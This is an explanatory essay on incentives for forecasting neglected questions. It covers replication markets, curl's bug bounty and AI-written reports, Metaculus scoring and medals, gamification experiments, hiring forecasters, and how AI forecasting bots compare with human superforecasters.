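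*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, by Mody and colleagues (2026), reports a later check of the forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets was right about 73% of the time. repliCATS, a rival SCORE team that had people discuss each claim in groups, was right 68% of the time. The difference amounts to about two of the 37 claims, and each percentage has a margin of error of around 15 percentage points.

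The two teams tied on another measure. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each team's forecasts had a 76% chance of ranking them in the right order. These results give no reason to prefer trading to discussion.

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that SCORE researchers tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them, so someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about half the time.

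It is hard to know how much of the 73% came from the traders. Charles Twardy, who led Replication Markets, said a simple rule using p-values (a standard measure of statistical evidence) was only a few points less accurate than the crowd on data from earlier projects, so the project used such a rule to set the starting prices. Twardy hoped traders would concentrate on other evidence and raise accuracy above 80%, but they didn't.

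Three other SCORE teams built automated systems to assess replicability. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that the systems' scores somewhat resembled human judgments but didn't separate the claims that replicated from those that didn't. A later public contest is described in the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. No team in the first round beat a forecast that used no information about the papers. Every team beat it in the second round, but only some did in the third.

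### Smaller markets with more and less to go on

The 73% matches the result of four earlier projects that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled in *Predicting replicability*. Those projects gave each trader $50 or $100 to trade with and used Hanson's market maker. The last row of the table covers a later set of markets in DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme (NGS2). Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) describe these markets in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*.

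| Project | Findings | Traders | Markets right | Average price | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 45–47 | 70% | 56% | 38% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 97 | 61% | 75% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 78 | 75% | 64% | 46% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 92 | 86% | 63% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | | 73% | 63% | 49% |
| NGS2 | 22 | 39 | 50% | 58% | 27% |

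Surveys of the same people were right on 66% of the 103 findings, compared with 73% for the markets. But the participants answered the surveys first and could see what others thought when they traded. The markets' advantage may therefore have come less from trading than from giving people a second chance to answer.

The NGS2 markets did worse than always predicting failure, which would have been right on 16 of the 22. Thin trading may be part of the reason. The average price over the second half of the trading period tracked the results better than the final price did, so a few late trades may have added noise to the final price. The number of traders is unlikely to be the main reason, though, because the psychology project had only a few more and was right 70% of the time.

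The questions themselves were harder. Traders in a replication market can see how strong the original evidence was, but the NGS2 traders had to forecast new experiments on how groups innovate in an online game, with no original result to look at. With only 22 hypotheses, Viganola and colleagues can't say which explanation is right.

The payments gave people very little reason to study any one hypothesis. Each trader had $25 for the 22 markets, or about $1.14 per market. For the survey, Viganola and colleagues chose one person and one hypothesis at random and paid up to $100 according to the Brier score. This rewards honesty, but research that improved a score by 0.09 would add only $9 if both the person and the hypothesis were chosen. With 39 people and 22 hypotheses, the expected gain is about one cent. The participants probably took part because they were interested.

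### Paying for a finished piece of work

A bounty suits questions that take a long time to resolve, because the sponsor can judge the work as soon as it arrives. It also suits people who are good at finding evidence but don't want to forecast. A sponsor could pay for a summary of whooping cough vaccination rates, or for a comment that points out a missing data source or an error in someone else's forecast.

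Open bounties can waste a lot of work. If five equally skilled people each spend $150 worth of time on a summary and the sponsor pays only for the best one, the bounty must be at least $750 to make entering worthwhile. The sponsor then gets five summaries but may need only one.

Bounties work better for finding errors than for writing summaries, because an error is often easier to check than to find. Software companies have long applied this principle through bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report security flaws. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program that billions of people use indirectly, began offering bounties in 2019.

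For several years the programme worked well. It received almost 600 reports in its first six years, and it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities by the time it ended, or roughly $1,150 each. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from about 15% in 2024 to below 5% in 2025, as people began sending in reports written by AI.

Reviewing the reports cost more than the bounties. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated in July 2025 that each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, according to CoClaw, a website that recounts the programme's end. If a report takes 3.5 hours of work in total, towards the low end of that estimate, reviewers spend 23 hours for each vulnerability they confirm when 15% of reports are real, and 70 hours when 5% are. At $50 an hour, 70 hours costs $3,500, about three times the average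 bounty.

Stenberg tried to keep the bad reports out. A new form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open another account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. curl ended the bounty in January 2026.

### More reports without the money

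In March 2026 curl began accepting reports through its old platform again, but without paying for them. According to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), it then received twice as many reports as in 2025, almost all written with the help of AI, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were guessing in the hope of a reward, but AI tools also improved during those months. When Stenberg asked, developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and more than 20 other projects said they had seen the same change. Better tools are the more likely explanation, since those projects had not all recently stopped paying bounties.

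By May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *26th May 2026*. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Daniel's week* that it received about ten a day during one stretch of October. If each still took 3.5 hours, ten reports would require 35 hours of reviewing a day from a security team that had seven members in 2025.

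In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects advice he received to ignore anything made with AI. The reports are too wordy but usually accurate, he writes, and ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed. Accurate reports create more work than the bad ones reviewers could dismiss in 2025, because someone also has to fix the problem.

A bounty's acceptance rate can depend heavily on what counts as useful. In November, a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source software, which curl had signed up for, reported 45 vulnerabilities to the project in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, confirms five of them as vulnerabilities and classes another 36 as ordinary bugs. A bounty that paid only for vulnerabilities would have accepted 11% of the reports, while one that paid for any real fault would have accepted 91%.

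curl has had its best results with a group it knows well. Engineers at the security company Aisle examined the code with their own AI tools for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the skilled people who backed up the tools' findings. Aisle's staff also contributed several dozen changes to the code themselves. An open call attracts people whom a sponsor would never have thought to ask, but a known team can do much of the checking before the sponsor sees anything.

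### Deposits, fees and time to review

Requiring a deposit with each report could have helped curl in 2025. Suppose the bounty is $1,150 and a careless report has a 1% chance of success. That report is worth $11.50 on average, which is good pay for the few minutes it takes to generate with AI. If the reporter has to put down $20 and loses it when the report fails, they lose $8.30 on average. A careful researcher with a 50% chance of success would still expect to make $565. Bans would also work better, because a banned reporter who opened a new account would still need a deposit for every report.

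The same $20 deposit would deter few of the reports sent in late 2026. A report with a 15% chance of success would still be worth about $155 to the sender after allowing for the deposit. A fee that covered the $175 cost of reviewing a report would stop most of them, including many that identify real flaws.

Deposits also give a sponsor a reason to reject work, since it keeps the deposit when it does. It could return the deposit for any honest attempt, but then somebody has to decide which attempts were honest. A sponsor could avoid both problems by giving forfeited deposits to charity.

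In forecasting contests, an entry fee makes it expensive to open many accounts in order to win more random draws or bet on both extremes. The fee doesn't encourage research, and neither does a fixed payment for taking part. It attracts people who overrate their chances and puts off those who are curious but unsure. A neglected question may have only a few potential entrants, so losing even some of them matters.

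Limits on submissions protect reviewers without charging anyone. curl now allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes. Since 26 October 2026 it has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says over 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity, so public reporting opens most of the work to outsiders.

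Public review would suit research on forecasting questions even better, because a summary of whooping cough data contains nothing an attacker could use. But the sponsor still has to decide whom to pay. If a $150 bounty attracts 30 summaries and each takes 20 minutes to read, the reading costs $500 at $50 an hour. The sponsor could ask for a short outline first, spend three minutes on each, and invite only the three people with the best outlines to write a full summary. The reading would then cost $125.

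## Points, badges and track records

Forecasting sites without betting pay people mostly in reputation. They publish scores, rank people on leaderboards and award badges to those near the top.

A good record can also lead to paid work. The company behind Good Judgment Open recruits its "Superforecasters" from the top 2% of the site's users. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the "Superforecaster" title as a form of career capital. Metaculus hopes people will list its medals on their résumés.

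### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus uses two scores, both built on the log score. For a yes-or-no question, the Baseline score is 100 × (log₂(*p*) + 1), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% scores zero. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the event happens and loses 132 if it doesn't. The three hours of research in the earlier examples, which move a forecast from 50% to 80% or 20%, add 28 Baseline points on average.

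The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else on the same question:

100 × (ln(*p*) − the average ln(*p*) of the other forecasters)

These scores add up to zero on every question. Suppose three people forecast whooping cough cases. Two know nothing and say 50%, while the third does the research and says 80%. If the event happens, the researcher gets 47 points and the others lose 23.5 each. If it doesn't, the researcher loses 92 and the others gain 46 each. The researcher expects to gain 19 points.

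The researcher still expects 19 points on a question with 300 forecasters if the other 299 say 50%. The number of forecasters makes no difference by itself, but it matters how much the others know and whether someone could copy them instead of doing the research.

| Forecasters | What the others know | Expected Peer score with research | Best expected score without research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing; both say 50% | 19 | 0 |
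| 3 | Both already have the same evidence | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | Nothing; all say 50% | 19 | 0 |
| 300 | 200 have the same evidence and 99 say 50% | 6 | 6, by copying the median |

Research on the neglected question earns more points when the alternative is a popular question that many people have already studied, where anyone who can see the median forecast gets the same 6 points without work. But if the neglected question's only other forecasters are two epidemiologists, three hours of research would only bring a newcomer level with them, and copying the crowd on the popular question would earn more.

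Copying also hurts the researcher more in a small group. If one of the two other forecasters copies the 80% forecast, the researcher's expected lead falls from 19 points to 10. One copier among 299 other forecasters would hardly change it.

Metaculus' older points system, used until late 2023, favoured popular questions. One part of the score rewarded accuracy and another rewarded beating other forecasters. As the number of forecasters on a question rose from three to 300, the weight on accuracy in Metaculus' published formulas rose from 47 to 97, and the weight on beating others rose from 4 to 104. The same research therefore earned about 13 points for accuracy on a question with three forecasters and 27 on one with 300. Metaculus dropped the system largely because it was hard to understand, but the change also removed this penalty for working on neglected questions.

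### How coverage affects the choice of question

Metaculus averages each score over the time a question is open, counting the time before a person's first forecast as zero. Coverage is the share of that time the person has a forecast in place. Someone who joins halfway through has 50% coverage and earns half as much from the same lead.

In tournaments, Metaculus ranks people by their total Peer score. A skipped question counts as zero, so people have a reason to answer any question on which they expect to beat the others. Prizes are proportional to the square of the total, so a person with twice as many points gets four times as much money.

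The Peer Accuracy medal uses an average instead. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* explains that the site divides a person's total Peer score by their total coverage, and treats any coverage below 30 questions as 30. Suppose someone has earned 300 points on 30 questions with full coverage, for an average of 10. Earning 19 points on a neglected question would raise the average to 10.3, but earning 5 would lower it to 9.8, even though the person did better than the other forecasters. Someone with 200 points from 20 questions would gain in either case, because the site would still divide their total by 30.

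Before 2024, the average score ignored coverage, which discouraged people from joining questions late. Metaculus gave the example of someone who averages 20 points over 40 questions and joins another halfway through. If they do as well as usual from then on, they score 10, and their average falls to 19.8. Weighting by coverage keeps it at 20. The weighting helps neglected questions, since people may not find them until long after they open.

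Requiring at least 30 answered questions makes it harder to win by luck. When Metaculus tried ranking people by a simple average, those at the top had answered fewer than five questions, and after it set a minimum of 30, the winners had answered barely more than that. The minimum doesn't stop people from entering many contests and publicising only their best result. Someone with a 5% chance of a medal in each of 20 unrelated contests has a 64% chance of winning at least one.

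### Points for quantity and appearance

Baseline medals go to the people with the highest total, which rewards quick forecasts on easy questions. If an event is 99% certain, saying so takes a minute and earns 92 points on average, more than three times what the three hours of research earn. Metaculus intends this score for people who enjoy forecasting on everything. It awards the Peer medal separately, and nobody earns Peer points on a question where everyone says 99%.

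The older points also rewarded copying. One of Sempere and Lawsen, then among Metaculus' top 50 forecasters, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months just by repeating the median forecast. Metaculus now hides the median when many tournament questions open, so early forecasters have to form their own view, and it can give extra weight to forecasts made during that period.

On sites that rank people by average Brier score, people can improve their rank by avoiding uncertain questions. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. The whooping cough researcher who has worked out that the chance is 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16, and so would protect their record by not submitting a forecast. Sempere and Lawsen suggest giving people the score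 of the median forecast on any question they skip. Skipping would then be no better than copying the median, and people could improve their record only by forecasting better than the median.

Sempere and Lawsen also found a flaw in Good Judgment Open's scoring, which averaged a forecaster's score only up to the moment a question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". The best strategy is to forecast 74% for the first two weeks, because those weeks make up the whole score if the event happens but less than 4% of it if it doesn't. Good Judgment told them that it knew about the problem and that its in-house site for Superforecasters used a proper scoring rule. Metaculus avoids the problem by averaging up to the planned closing date, with scores of zero for the time after an early resolution.

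Manifold users found a way to improve their profit graphs without forecasting better. According to Manifold's *What is the liquidity pool?*, they subsidised a market, placed a bet in it and then withdrew the subsidy. Presumably the graph showed the profit on the bet but not the matching loss on the subsidy. Manifold no longer lets people withdraw subsidies, and it adds each subsidy to the market gradually, at random times.

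Rankings can also discourage people from sharing evidence. One leading forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less on Metaculus, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that the comments helped rivals. The organisers of one tournament on AI progress responded by requiring at least three comments from each participant. Metaculus also awards medals for comments that other users upvote.

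### Play money and real money

Manifold's play money works much like points, since its main value to most users is the record it creates. In the best-known comparison with real money, a 2004 study by Emile Servan-Schreiber, Justin Wolfers and colleagues, a play-money exchange and a real-money exchange predicted the results of 208 American football games about equally well.

This is poor evidence about whooping cough, because no enthusiasts research it without pay. Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment with Manifold's redeemable currency doesn't settle the question either, because it measured how quickly prices recovered, not how accurate they were.

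A comparison of current sites would be more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* mentions a plan to test the blog's view that Polymarket usually does worse than Metaculus, but the test never took place. Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because only Polymarket relies on trading.

A better test would randomly assign people to play-money or real-money markets on the same few hundred dull questions and record how long they spent on research.

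### More work of the same quality

Several experiments have tested points and badges on other kinds of work. *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation* (Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues, 2017) reports one in which 273 people wrote tags describing the mood of 15 abstract paintings. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no score, points alone, points with levels, or points with a leaderboard of four invented rivals. Two judges rated how well each tag fitted, from 1 to 3.

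| What people saw | Average number of tags | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 54 | 1.44 |
| Points | 64 | 1.39 |
| Points and levels | 73 | 1.44 |
| Points and a leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 |

People with a leaderboard wrote 39% more tags, but the differences in quality were no larger than chance could explain. Every tag earned 100 points however well it fitted, so people had no reason to take more care. The extra tags would still be useful to someone who wanted many of them, but a sponsor who needs one careful forecast gains little from several ordinary ones.

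In an earlier experiment, *Disassembling Gamification* (2013), Mekler, Tuch and colleagues also told some people that their tags would help science. They didn't write more tags, but the share that made sense rose from about 93% to 94%. The effect was small, but telling forecasters who will use their answers costs a sponsor almost nothing.

Badges had a similar effect in a class of more than 1,000 students, who wrote practice questions and answered each other's. Denny's *Do badges work?* reports that a random half of the class could see and earn badges over four weeks in 2012. Those students answered 22% more questions than the rest, with no loss of accuracy. But they didn't write more questions, and writing them is slower than answering them and closer to research.

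Recognition can have a lasting effect on activity. *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) describes an experiment with 12,182 users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Randomly chosen users received a single anonymous upvote, which made them about 15% more likely to answer another question. The effect lasted at least four months, and the quality of their answers stayed about the same.

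The results vary. *Measuring the Effect of “Bottom-Up” Gamification* cites work by Feyisetan and colleagues in which points, badges and leaderboards made image labelling cheaper and more accurate. But none of these tasks required hours of research on a question that would take months to settle.

### Does anyone see work on a dull question?

Status depends on other people noticing, and a question with three forecasters has almost no audience. Jiang cites a natural experiment on Chinese Wikipedia. When a block cut off some users, those who still had access began to contribute less, apparently because fewer people would benefit from their work.

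*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines 41 studies of volunteers on software projects and similar sites. People who cared more about recognition tended to contribute more, but mainly on sites that displayed points, ranks or badges. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding a leaderboard would make people work harder.

Some of Metaculus' medals favour popular subjects. Its medal for writing questions depends on how many people answer them. Someone who writes 20 questions gets a score of 20 if each attracts 200 forecasters, but less than 1 if each attracts three.

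A tournament ranking avoids this problem because people look at the total instead of the individual questions. A lead of 19 points on whooping cough counts as much as 19 points on an election, even if nobody opens the whooping cough page. Metaculus reports that in a late 2024 tournament it ran for AI forecasting programs, nine of the top ten had answered at least 80% of the questions. Programs don't get bored, though, and can make another forecast with very little extra work. A person would need 120 hours to spend three hours on each of 40 questions, so they would probably guess on many of them.

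A well-known client can also provide an audience. Metaculus says the CDC included probability estimates from Metaculus forecasters in its official outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. The season before, Metaculus ran a flu forecasting challenge with a public leaderboard and named winners. It found that giving more weight to people with good records tended to improve the combined forecasts of when flu would peak and how high. So some skilled people worked on a subject with few fans, but the winners also received cash, so it's impossible to tell how much of their effort came from wanting status.

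Even a high rank may mean little to outsiders. The commentator Richard Hanania compares the best forecasters on Metaculus to the best player in a recreational softball league, and argues that the most talented people have better-paid work to do. That is a bigger problem for a sponsor who wants the best forecasters in the world than for one who just needs someone to read the whooping cough data.

A sponsor could also give neglected questions more weight. Metaculus already lets tournament organisers change a question's weight, usually to stop closely related questions from counting too much. Tripling the weight of the whooping cough question would raise the expected reward for research from 19 points to 58. Some of the extra research would probably come at the expense of other questions in the tournament, so the sponsor would have to decide which ones could manage with less.

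## Hiring people or AI systems to answer assigned questions

Even if a tournament gives a question about whooping cough triple weight, every forecaster can still ignore it. A sponsor who wants an answer can hire forecasters, assign them the question and pay for their time. At $50 an hour, three hours of research costs $150, regardless of whether the forecast starts at 50% or 5% or how long the question takes to resolve.

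Hiring also avoids much of the duplicated work in contests, where 20 entrants might all download the same CDC table. A sponsor can ask one person to study vaccination rates and another to fit a model to past case counts, and neither has a reason to hide the results from the other.

But the sponsor can't easily see what a forecaster does with the three hours. Someone could guess in five minutes, or paste the question into a chatbot, and still charge $150. To help, a bonus for accuracy would still have to be $500 under the two-bet rule, so the sponsor would spend $550 on average for $150 of work.

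The prospect of more work is a cheaper incentive, but only a sponsor with more questions to ask can offer it. Suppose the sponsor pays $60 an hour, $10 more than the forecaster could earn elsewhere, and plans to assign 40 more questions that take three hours each. Losing the job would cost the forecaster $30 per question, or $1,200 in all. Skipping the research on one question saves three hours, worth $150 elsewhere, so it doesn't pay if the sponsor has at least a one-in-eight chance of noticing and hiring someone else. Asking for a written explanation and spending 20 minutes on it would cost about $17 and should make careless work easier to spot.

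### Whom to hire

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) sorts the signs of forecasting skill into five groups, roughly from strongest to weakest. The first is accuracy on questions that have already resolved, and the second is closeness to other people's forecasts. The third is behaviour, such as how often someone logs in or updates a forecast. The fourth is results on tests of reasoning and personality, and the fifth is knowledge of the subject, including what appears on a résumé. A sponsor can therefore learn something from a forecaster's engagement, but less than from past scores.

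One proposal is that a sponsor with enough time and money should start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. It can take that many questions to identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster can say 80% or 20% on every question while another can manage only 70% or 30%, and both are well calibrated. If their mistakes are unrelated, it takes about 100 questions before the better forecaster has a 95% chance of getting the better average Brier score.

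Full research on 100 trial questions would cost $15,000 per candidate, so most sponsors will do better to recruit from a site where people already have track records. Metaculus chooses its Pro Forecasters this way, and also looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly.

A much shorter test may also help. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), DellaVigna and Pope asked people to forecast how hard online workers would work at a simple task under 15 different incentives, such as higher pay or comparisons with other workers. The forecasters were 208 academics, 147 economics PhD students, 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 online workers. Before forecasting, everyone saw the results for three pay rates.

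Full professors' forecasts were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors', and academics who had published on an incentive forecast its effect no better than those who hadn't. As a group, the academics forecast the results more accurately than the undergraduates, MBA students and online workers, but the PhD students did at least as well as the academics. All the groups were about equally good at ranking the incentives by effectiveness.

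Forecasters' accuracy on a single incentive predicted their accuracy on the others well. Among people outside academic economics, a forecaster who was 100 points closer on that incentive was about 30 points closer on the rest. DellaVigna and Pope used this accuracy, along with measures of effort and confidence, to pick out the top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students, who beat the academics by 15%.

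The evidence on effort is weaker. Online workers who took longer were more accurate, but there was much less sign of this in the other groups. People who clicked through to the instructions or tried the task did no better. Online workers who rushed may have been careless, in which case paying a careful person for another hour would achieve little. These forecasts also depended mostly on judgment, since there was little to look up. Extra time probably helps more with questions about whooping cough, where someone can study years of case counts.

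A sponsor who hires a few people instead of attracting a crowd gets fewer independent views, but a few can be enough. In DellaVigna and Pope's data, the average forecast of five academics was much more accurate than a single academic's forecast. The average of all 208 was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics.

### Asking traders what they think

A sponsor who hires a panel also has to decide whether its members should trade or just state probabilities. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people do both. They randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market on world politics, as part of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Each trader had to state the probability of the event before placing an order. The market covered 113 questions, which stayed open for 102 days on average.

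| Forecast | Brier score (50% scores 0.5) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Plain average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent fifth of them | 0.249 |
| With more weight on people with good records | 0.217 |
| With the result also pushed towards 0 or 100% | 0.210 |
| Average of that forecast and the market price | 0.210 |

The last adjustment to the stated probabilities turns 70% into about 84%. It corrects for people being too cautious because each knows only part of the evidence. Dana and colleagues chose the settings using earlier data, so they weren't fitting the method to the answers.

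The difference between 0.227 and 0.210 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.15). Averaging the two methods beat the price alone more reliably (*p* = 0.004), so the traders' statements contained information that the price did not reflect. How Dana and colleagues pooled the statements mattered more than whether they used trading or asking, since a plain average of the statements did clearly worse than the market.

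But the traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, and a sponsor who only asks people has no price to show them. If only three newcomers answer a question, the sponsor also has no records to weight them by and would be left with something close to the plain average.

Payment didn't depend on accuracy. Anyone who traded on at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card, which works out to at most $10 per question. But good forecasters could also win a place on a leaderboard or an invitation to join the Superforecasters.

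A more recent comparison also favours asking selected people. According to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), its panel's forecasts for 16 races scored 0.086 the day before the election, against 0.101 for Polymarket (lower is better). Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was too close to call at the time. With a Republican win, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. Good Judgment sells the panel's forecasts. The races also weren't independent. The panel gave Democrats better odds than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four, so one correct judgment about the national mood could account for much of the gap.

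### How an AI system makes a forecast

A sponsor can also assign the research to an AI system. In Metaculus' contests for forecasting programs (bots), a new question opens every two hours, day and night, and closes 90 minutes later. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* reports that its own 65 bots answered an average of 307 of the 327 questions in early 2026. They missed the others because of problems such as service outages and badly formatted answers.

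Each of those bots searches for recent news and gives a language model the results along with the question's rules. The model has to work out how much time is left and what will happen if nothing changes, then describe one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The bot runs this five times and takes the median of the five probabilities. If the runs on whooping cough gave 62%, 70%, 71%, 74% and 85%, the median would be 71%.

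The best systems do more research. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final probability.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 Metaculus analyses, lists other habits of successful bots. In a survey of bot makers, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said they rigorously calculated base rates (how often similar events have happened before), compared with 7% of the bottom half of winners. Adjusting a bot's forecasts to correct for its past errors improved Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Many winners also prevent their bots from giving extreme probabilities. A bot that forecasts 99% when the others forecast 90% gains about 10 Peer points if the event happens and loses 230 if it doesn't.

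AI systems make careless mistakes too. Some bots have treated open questions as settled and made near-certain forecasts. One lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error.

The sponsor can buy effort from an AI system directly, by paying for more computing. Metaculus ran eight models in two versions, identical except that one did more reasoning before answering. That version scored better in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, for example, it averaged 11.3 points against 4.6. The eight results aren't quite independent, because all the pairs answered the same questions, but they are clearer evidence that paid effort improves accuracy than any of the experiments on people.

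### AI systems against people and prices

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. In Metaculus's spring contest, ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 of the bots' questions. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it together. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their scores on other questions, then compared the two teams using 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are those assigned to the actual outcome.

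The bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it averaged −0.26 in the summer contest, and the Pros' lead was far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20.03. If the Pros gave 70% to what happened, a score of −20 means the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%.

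Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The Pros may have had help from AI, since *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that human forecasters use it too.

ForecastBench has produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not detect a difference in accuracy between superforecasters and systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. But the human forecasts dated from 2024, so the Institute had to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

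Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that its own panel does better by working in teams. Good Judgment competes with AI forecasters for clients, but its criticism of ForecastBench is fair. It applies less to Metaculus' contests, where the Pros were forecasting at the time and could talk to each other.

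*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people.

AI has matched bookmakers at predicting football matches. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested seven models on 104 matches. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a Brier score of 0.497, and the bookmakers' final odds scored 0.498. But few subjects have more published analysis than football, so this result is weak evidence of how well AI would predict less-studied subjects such as whooping cough.

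### The price of a forecast

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The $50 hourly rate used here is consistent with that cost. Ten people spending three hours each would cost $1,500, not including the cost of writing the question and combining the answers.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked FutureSearch's system how likely Americans were to get half as many respiratory infections by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Forecasting bots can be cheaper. *AI forecasting in 2026* puts the running costs of the top 15 prize winners at about $1.40 a question, based on Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which 39 developers answered after a contest in late 2025.

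| Who forecasts | Cost per question | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | $1,500 | Three hours each at $50 an hour |
| Dana and colleagues' traders | Up to $1,184 | $250 for each of 535 people, over 113 questions |
| One person | $150 | Three hours at $50 an hour |
| Everyone in Metaculus' spring bot contest | $168 | $50,000 in prizes, over 297 questions |
| FutureSearch | $8 | What Alexander paid |
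| A leading bot | $1.40 | Running costs only |

The $1.40 leaves out the cost of building the bot. Some of the top ten bots took less than 40 hours to build, and others took more than four months. Forty hours at $50 an hour comes to $2,000, or about $7 a question if the bot answers 297 questions. Having a person spend twenty minutes checking an answer costs about twice as much as FutureSearch's forecast.

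The difference is greatest on large projects. Fradkin and Karger's $10 million plan for markets on AI and jobs could involve 4,980 contracts. At $8 each, AI forecasts for all of them would cost about $40,000. Repeating each forecast monthly until its contract resolved would bring the total to about $1.3 million. The markets might still be worthwhile, since traders could add information that the AI system lacks. But a sponsor could buy the AI forecasts first and see how much room for improvement remained.

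### Questions with little to read and no price to copy

As the earlier ForecastBench comparison showed, an AI system can score well just by repeating a market price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. It also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did as well as the market but drew heavily on market prices in its explanations. Neglected questions have no such prices, so these results could overstate how well AI would do on them.

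The other half of ForecastBench provides more encouraging evidence. The Institute uses templates to generate these questions from public data, such as economic statistics and counts of armed conflict, rather than taking them from prediction markets. Many are as dull as the whooping cough question. In July 2026, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in early results. The Institute suggests that language models have an advantage here because the work is largely looking up figures and calculating base rates. The whooping cough question requires the same kind of work, since the CDC publishes regular counts.

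An AI system is likely to do worse when there is little to read. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models answered 208 questions from Manifold using only what they had learned in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.273 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.284, both worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Both models' probabilities were overconfident, though they still contained some information, since Sonnet had a 68% chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't.

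Test results differ on how much search helps AI forecasting. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a live test in which removing search made a system's Brier score 3.6 times as high (higher is worse). But when Metaculus tested the same older model with different search tools, a version with no research didn't do clearly worse than the one using the standard news search. Many of the Metaculus questions may have been answerable from general knowledge and base rates. Neither test focused on obscure subjects.

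A hired person can also gather unpublished information. Someone forecasting screwworm cases could phone vets in the affected counties to ask what they are seeing, whereas the systems described here work from what they can find online. For a question like that, paying a person $150 may be better value than paying $8 for another search of the same few pages.

AI systems also have trouble with some questions that sponsors particularly want answered. A health department might ask how many whooping cough cases there would be if it ran a booster campaign. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

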